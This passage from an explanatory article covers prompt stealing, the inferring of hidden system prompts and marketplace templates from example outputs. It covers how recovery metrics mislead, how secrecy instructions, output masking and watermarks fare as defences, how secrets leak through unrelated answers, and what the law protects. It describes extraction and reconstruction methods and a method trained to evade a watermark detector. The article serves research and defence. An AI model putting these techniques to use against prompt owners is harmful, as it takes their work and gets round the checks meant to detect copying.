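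*Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* describes an entry that scored 0.657, which was 0.059 behind the winners. The winning score was therefore about 0.72, less than 0.1 above the score of the fixed sentence, which ignored the evidence.

*Solution Summary* criticises the choice of measure because a general instruction and a specific one can produce the same rewrite. The contestant would have preferred perplexity, which here would measure how well the model predicts the rewritten text when given a guessed prompt. Perplexity would have exposed the fixed sentence, but it would also have favoured the verbatim prompt.

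The contest compared only the wording of prompts, whereas Yang and colleagues tested PRSA by running the prompts and comparing the outputs. A single string could not have imitated emails, code and travel guides all at once. The contest therefore doesn't show that PRSA's results are equally uninformative, but it does show why every table of results should include a low-effort guess.

### Measuring style in image prompts

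Studies of image prompts have looked more closely at which parts of a prompt are hard to recover. An image prompt usually names a subject and adds modifiers for qualities such as style, lighting and composition. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) points out that "a portrait of a woman" describes the subject of the *Mona Lisa*, but the modifiers would have to account for its style and artistic value. A score that mostly reflects the subject therefore misses what is distinctive about the prompt.

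*Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023) compares its own method, PromptStealer, with CLIP Interrogator, a widely used tool. Images generated from the recovered prompts had a pixel similarity to the originals of 0.90 for PromptStealer and 0.89 for CLIP Interrogator, so the two look equally good on that measure. On similarity between the recovered and original prompts' modifiers, however, PromptStealer scored 0.43 and CLIP Interrogator 0.01. The modifier score is strict, since it treats "digital art" and "digital painting" as different, but strictness alone can't explain such a large gap.

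Deng, Li and colleagues argued in *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* (August 2026) that common measures had made image-prompt recovery look more successful than it was. One popular measure compares the recovered prompt with the image it generates, so a wrong prompt can score well if it describes its own image accurately. They found that this measure had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with how closely the recovered prompts and images matched the originals.

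They proposed two replacements. *Style similarity* uses a model trained to recognise colour, texture and artistic style while paying less attention to content. *Prompt significance* combines the similarity of the prompts with the similarity of the images:

PS = T · (I − I₀) / (I₁ − I₀)

Here T is the similarity between the hidden and recovered prompts, and I is the similarity between the original image and one generated from the recovered prompt. I₀ is the original image's average similarity to 100 unrelated images, and I₁ is its similarity to another image generated from the hidden prompt. If I is 0.7, I₀ is 0.5 and I₁ is 0.9, dividing I by I₁, as the marketplace test does for text, gives 0.78. Subtracting I₀ from both first gives 0.5, because it removes the similarity that even unrelated images share.

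The formula does not weight words individually. Omitting a modifier lowers the score only to the extent that it changes the image or the prompt's embedding, which is arguably the right measure of the word's importance.

By these measures, Deng and colleagues found existing methods "not as effective as reported", especially at recovering the words that contribute most to an image. They say that one method, which appears to be PromptStealer under another name, recovers only 9.88% of modifiers. That is hard to reconcile with the similarity of 0.43 in the 2023 paper unless the two teams counted modifiers differently or used different prompts. The disagreement over PRSA is similar.

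The researchers' own method, PromptThief, scores more than 16% higher than earlier methods on both new measures. Some of that lead is expected, because they trained PromptThief with rewards for style similarity and prompt similarity, and prompt similarity is also a factor in PS. But the criticism of older measures doesn't depend on PromptThief's success.

Deng and colleagues also treat reusability as a separate goal. They replace the subject in a recovered prompt and check whether the style stays the same. *Vulnerability of Text-to-Image Models to Prompt Template Stealing* uses human raters for a similar test, and they judge only style when the subject is new. A researcher studying text prompts could likewise check whether a kettle advertisement has the right tone and layout without expecting its content to match the phone example.

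### What a test of generality needs

For the advertising template, the held-out inputs should include products unlike the phone, such as a kettle or a funeral plan. It would also help to report the score for the phone separately. A recovered prompt that scores 0.95 on the phone and 0.60 on the kettle has lost much of the template's generality, and averaging the two scores would hide that loss.

The test should include a generic prompt, written from the listing's title and category by someone who hasn't seen the example output. Adapting the correction in PS to text gives

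G = (S(p̂) − S(g)) / (S(p) − S(g))

S is the average similarity between a prompt's outputs and the hidden prompt's outputs on new inputs. It is calculated for the recovered prompt p̂, the generic prompt g, and fresh runs of the hidden prompt p. G is 0 if the recovered prompt is no better than the generic one and 1 if it is as good as running the hidden prompt again. In the laptop example, S(p) was 0.8. If the generic and recovered prompts both score 0.6, the recovered prompt gets 0.75 on the marketplace test's ratio but a G of 0. G becomes unreliable when S(g) is almost as high as S(p), but in that case the hidden prompt adds so little that there is hardly any reason to buy or copy it.

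Yang and colleagues show that PRSA outperforms the other recovery methods they tested, but they do not report how it compares with a competent guess from the listing's title.

Random inputs will usually miss rare instructions. If a template's safety warning applies to one product in twenty, two random products have a 90% chance of missing it, and a researcher would need 59 products for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Reading the hidden prompt and writing an input for each condition is much easier, such as a toy for the safety warning or a 4 in the Math application's calculator mode.

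Even then, an overall similarity score may not show the failure. A toy advertisement without its warning can match the original in tone, layout and nearly every sentence, and pass all three of the marketplace test's thresholds, so the researcher has to check for the warning directly.

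## Can prompt owners prevent recovery?

The safety warning for children's products is the easiest part of the advertising template to protect, because outsiders have no evidence of it if the prompt's seller never shows a toy advertisement. The tone, title, emoji and tags appear in every advertisement, and the seller can't conceal them in a listing without hiding what buyers are paying for. Most published defences instead aim to stop an application from disclosing its own prompt.

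### Instructions to keep the prompt secret

Many developers add a line telling the model to refuse questions about its instructions, which does reduce leaking. When Yang and colleagues tried the leaking method PLEAK on protected applications, it either did extremely well or failed completely. The developers confirmed that the applications were protected but didn't explain how. PRSA still copied about half of those applications, probably because the protections blocked direct disclosure but not ordinary answers.

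Any instruction of this kind is likely to have the same gap. Write d for the protective instruction. A developer wants d to leave normal service unchanged, so for an ordinary input x

P(y | p, d, x) ≈ P(y | p, x)

If a defense leaves ordinary answers unchanged, they contain as much evidence about the hidden prompt p as before. *PSM* (2025) has a language model write and refine a protective suffix for the system prompt, looking for one that resists extraction queries without making the application less useful. Keeping the application useful also keeps its ordinary answers informative about p.

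*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* describes two other approaches. PromptKeeper checks each response before the user sees it, comparing its average log-likelihood with that of answers to harmless requests. Prompt stealing needs only answers to harmless requests, which should pass this check. A soft system prompt replaces the text with an optimised list of numbers that people can't read but that affects the model in the same way. Yang and colleagues hope soft prompts will also make a prompt's intent harder to infer from outputs, and are still investigating this. Soft prompts may not help, because one that preserved the original's behaviour exactly would produce the same outputs, and an outsider could infer just as much from them. Marketplace sellers also can't easily use soft prompts, since their buyers need text to paste into a chatbot.

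Changing the model may work better. Ye and colleagues found that altering how the target model samples its words did little to stop Inv²A, their inversion model. Adding random noise to some of the target's layers was more effective, because Inv²A relies on the model's internal representations. But only the company running the model can add the noise, and it may not stop PRSA, which doesn't use those representations.

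### Traces in unrelated answers

Even answers that have nothing to do with a secret can help to identify it. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in a model's context and collected its answers to other requests, filtering them strictly. They then scored every possible PIN s by how probable it made those answers:

score(s) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | s, xᵢ)

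With about 20 answers, the right PIN scored highest among 10,000 possibilities in 24 of 50 cases and was in the top five in 36. In a separate detection test, accuracy was still 44% when the prompt warned the model about leakage audits, compared with 20% for guessing.

This scoring requires the model's parameters. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results on eight proprietary models without using their parameters. Its method recovered 82% of four-digit secrets exactly from answers to ordinary requests. More capable models leaked more because, according to the paper, they follow instructions more closely.

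Neither result means that 20 advertisements would reveal a hidden template word for word. Choosing one PIN from 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of information (log₂ 10,000), or two-thirds of a bit per answer. A template of 200 tokens probably contains hundreds of bits, and nobody can list every possible template and score each one. The method is better suited to checking a short list of known prompts.

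### OWASP's advice to developers

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, states in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. It also says developers should keep passwords and other credentials out of the prompt.

The 2026 edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) says draws on thousands of real incidents, broadens this entry and renames it "hidden context exposure" (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). In *Hidden Context Exposure*, a Chinese-language article for developers, Eric (2026) writes that the entry now covers inferring or reconstructing hidden instructions without authorisation, as well as extracting them. Prompt stealing seems to fit that definition. According to SecureFlag, a security-training company, the guidance is to assume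 that outsiders can discover hidden context and to treat nothing in it as secret.

Eric also ran a small experiment with a Gemma 4 model and an invented policy, which he placed in the system prompt or one of three other parts of the hidden context. When the request asked for the policy, the model revealed at least two of its three facts in 19 of 20 runs. In nine of those runs, a filter searching for the policy's exact code would have missed the leak because the model put backslashes before the underscores. When the request asked only for a summary of public material, Eric saw no leak in any of the 20 answers. The PIN experiments support his warning against treating that result as proof of safety.

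OWASP's advice suits a developer whose customers also pay for data, tools and support. It is less useful to a marketplace seller, whose whole product is the prompt.

### Hiding part of the output

A seller can blank out some words in the phone advertisement. Yang and colleagues tried this with prompts for GPT-3.5 in the six categories they had used to test pruning. They replaced a fixed share of each output's words with asterisks, choosing the words at random. One sample begins, "Tired of phones that * or * juice halfway through the day?"

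When half of the words were hidden, PRSA's scores for meaning and syntax fell by more than 20%, while its structure score hardly changed. If those falls are relative to the usual averages of 0.80 and 0.88, the new averages are at most 0.64 and 0.70. Both are below the 0.75 needed for a successful copy, so hiding this many words would probably defeat many reconstructions.

Heavy obfuscation would also put off buyers. The researchers used GPT-2 as a stand-in for a human reader and measured the obfuscated text's perplexity, or how unexpected its words are to a language model. Above 30% obfuscation, perplexity exceeded 50, which they consider unfriendly to users. Asterisks may raise GPT-2's perplexity more than they would bother a buyer, but few buyers would want to judge copywriting with a third of the words missing.

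Random masking also hides the wrong things. If a feature appears n times and each instance is hidden with probability r, the chance of hiding them all is rⁿ. Five emoji would all disappear about 3% of the time at 50% obfuscation, and 0.2% of the time at 30%. A detail that appears once is much easier to hide, but the model often made it up, so an outsider trying to recover the prompt should leave it out anyway. In the researchers' sample, the asterisks cover "crisp" and "battery", while the casual tone is still obvious. A seller who chose the words by hand could protect more of the template with fewer gaps.

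### Making the output less like the prompt

Tan and colleagues recommend reducing the number of keywords and phrases that the prompt and output share. Ye and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since their encoder attends more to words that carry key information, which typically include words found in both texts.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea on one prompt, which asks the model to act as a resilience coach and give advice on adversity, stress and a positive mindset. The example output opens by repeating most of that request. In one edited version, they removed the role-play, formatting sentences, numbering and bullet words. In another, they replaced the opening and closing sentences about coaching with a distracting sentence about neuroscience. The table shows how closely the prompts recovered by their search method, T-GPS, matched the original. The scores for the edited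 versions are calculated from the reported decreases.

| Measure | Original output | Formatting and role removed | Distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.104 | 0.084 | 0.031 |
| METEOR | 0.470 | 0.358 | 0.280 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.342 | 0.245 | 0.264 |
| BERTScore | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.780 |

Both edits lowered every score, but a test on one prompt is very little evidence. The comparison also covers only the prompts' text, and a recovered prompt that no longer mentioned coaching could still produce useful advice on resilience. An outsider who knew about the trick could also ask a language model to ignore any sentence that didn't belong.

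Removing the opening sentence barely harms the product, because it only tells users what they asked for, but removing the numbering makes the seven pieces of advice harder to follow. The neuroscience sentence would annoy users if it appeared in every answer. If the seller added it only to the listing, the example would misrepresent what the prompt produces.

Tan and colleagues also suggest adding implicit conditions to the prompt, such as a role, tone, style or format. This may help against a plain request, but PRSA looks for these features. A new condition also changes the output, so the seller would have to want that change anyway.

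### Choosing what the listing shows

Yang and colleagues advised PromptBase and other companies to stop displaying full outputs and to remove high-risk prompts until better defences were ready. An excerpt is easier to read than a page of asterisks, and it hides whatever comes after the cut. If the phone advertisement stopped before its tags, an outsider would have to guess that the template asked for them. That guess might not be difficult, because tags are common in advertising prompts. The first sentence would still reveal the tone.

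A seller could also enter a detailed product description instead of "Mobile Phone", which would make it harder for PRSA to identify which features of the advertisement came from the template.

A seller can also choose an input that doesn't trigger the template's special rules, but buyers then can't judge what those rules are worth. Ratings from earlier customers could help, because they give evidence of quality without revealing any instructions. Extra examples would also reassure buyers, but they would make it easier for outsiders to recover the prompt.

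### Why PRSA's copies lose the watermark

An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it. *PromptCARE* (2023) adds a watermark to a prompt. To check for it later, the owner sends a suspect service a query containing a secret key. If the service uses the watermarked prompt, the key should affect its answer in a way that a statistical test can detect. The watermark should barely affect normal use, and it should survive synonym replacement or fine-tuning of the prompt. The key has to be short and fit naturally into the query, or the service might filter it out.

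Yang and colleagues put PromptCARE watermarks in prompts from six categories, copied the prompts with PRSA, and tested only the successful copies for the watermark. In this test, a p-value of 0.05 or more counts as a sign of the watermark, because it means the copy's behaviour did not differ significantly from the marked prompt's. Average p-values ranged from 0.0000019 for sports to 0.013 for advertisements, so no category showed the watermark.

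The researchers say this is because PRSA copies a prompt's function in different words, as a paraphrase does, whereas the copies in PromptCARE's own case studies stayed close to the originals. A simpler reason may be that the example output contains no trace of the watermark for PRSA to copy. The watermark is a conditional instruction, like the safety warning for toys. It is harmless in normal use because it responds only to a secret key, and the example input doesn't contain that key.

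The test treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence of copying. With too few outputs, it could easily miss a real difference and wrongly flag a prompt that wasn't copied.

*PromptCOS* (2025) needs only the text of a service's answers to detect a copied prompt. It adds a few tokens to the prompt that make the model produce a repeating signal when the owner checks for it. It also adjusts important words in the original prompt so that deleting the added tokens badly damages performance. This should deter someone who has obtained the prompt's text, for example through a leak, but someone who reconstructs the prompt from an advertisement never has the added tokens.

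### A watermark based on visible style

Deng and colleagues had more success with image prompts because their watermark doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. They first select valuable modifiers by discarding the most common 10% and ranking the rest by how much each changes the picture. A fixed image encoder then converts images into lists of numbers, and a small detector learns to distinguish images with the chosen modifiers' features from images without them. A recovered prompt that reproduces the style can trigger the detector even if its words are entirely different.

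The detector was right for 95% of images from the older prompt-stealing method PSteal and 89% from the researchers' own PromptThief. Changes in brightness, contrast and file compression made little difference. Cropping lowered the figures to 86% for PSteal and 77% for PromptThief.

These results show consistent detection as long as the person copying isn't trying to avoid it. When the researchers trained PromptThief to evade the detector, detection accuracy fell to 71%, and to 61% with a stronger penalty for being detected. They also give a mathematical guarantee, but it is weaker than it looks. For a detector with weights w, the score can change by at most ‖w‖/4 times the distance that an image's features move. Their stated limit, a distance of at least 2/‖w‖, is for a change of 0.5 in the score. But if the cut-off is 0.5, an image scoring 0.6 needs a change of only 0.1, which lowers the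 minimum distance to 0.4/‖w‖.

A style detector also can't distinguish copying from coincidence, since it would flag the work of an artist who independently thought of the same rare modifier. PromptCARE's secret key is much better evidence of copying when it works, because nobody would reproduce the response to the key by accident.

For text, the equivalent would be a distinctive feature in every output, such as an unusual sign-off. PRSA might well copy it, but an outsider could also notice it and remove it. A detector trained on a common style, such as chatty advertisements with emoji and tags, would also flag many copywriters who had never used the prompt.

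Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent recovery by slightly altering the example images to mislead an inversion method. PromptThief's style similarity fell only from 0.63 to 0.61, and returned to 0.63 after they trained it on altered images. Sellers of text prompts can alter their examples even less, because readers can see every changed word.

### Testing whether someone used a known prompt

An owner who suspects a competitor has an advantage over an outsider, because the owner already knows the hidden prompt p. The owner can compare it with g, a generic prompt for the same job, by adding up the evidence from the competitor's outputs:

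Σᵢ log [P(yᵢ | p, xᵢ) / P(yᵢ | g, xᵢ)]

A large positive total favours the owner's prompt. This is the PIN method with two candidates instead of 10,000, so it should need far less information. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. Without that access, the owner could run p on the same inputs as the competitor's service and test whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than would be expected by chance.

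Tests like these should be good at catching someone who resells the exact prompt. They are less reliable for reconstructions, as PRSA's tiny p-values suggest, because prompts that do the same job can produce measurably different wording. A looser test would catch more reconstructions, but it would also implicate people who independently wrote a similar prompt.

### What the law protects

A prompt can be a trade secret in the United States. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires that the owner take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information be valuable because other people don't generally know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. A system prompt behind a chat window could meet these conditions. A template that strangers can buy for a few dollars is less likely to qualify, unless the terms of sale require buyers to keep it confidential.

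Even a valid trade secret gives little protection against inference. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits acquiring secrets by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy, but expressly excludes reverse engineering from those means. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court described reverse engineering as "starting with the known product and working backward to divine the process". Inferring a prompt from a published example fits that description closely. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 likewise permits people to study and test publicly available products.

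Collecting outputs on a large scale may change the legal position. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court considered a case in which a competitor had used a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that the public availability of each quote didn't settle whether taking so many was improper. An outsider who sent an application thousands of queries might face a similar argument, but someone who read one listing probably would not. Tricking an application into printing its prompt is a harder case, since a court might regard it as misrepresentation.

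Copyright can protect a prompt that is long and original enough, but US law protects only its expression, not ideas, procedures or methods of operation. Copying the advertising template's text could therefore infringe, while asking for the same features in different words probably would not. The example output may have even less protection, because a 2025 US Copyright Office report on AI concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them the output's authors.

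A marketplace can forbid reconstruction in its terms of use even where the law does not. To enforce this, the seller would still have to show that a competitor's prompt came from the listing, and a reworded reconstruction provides little evidence of that.
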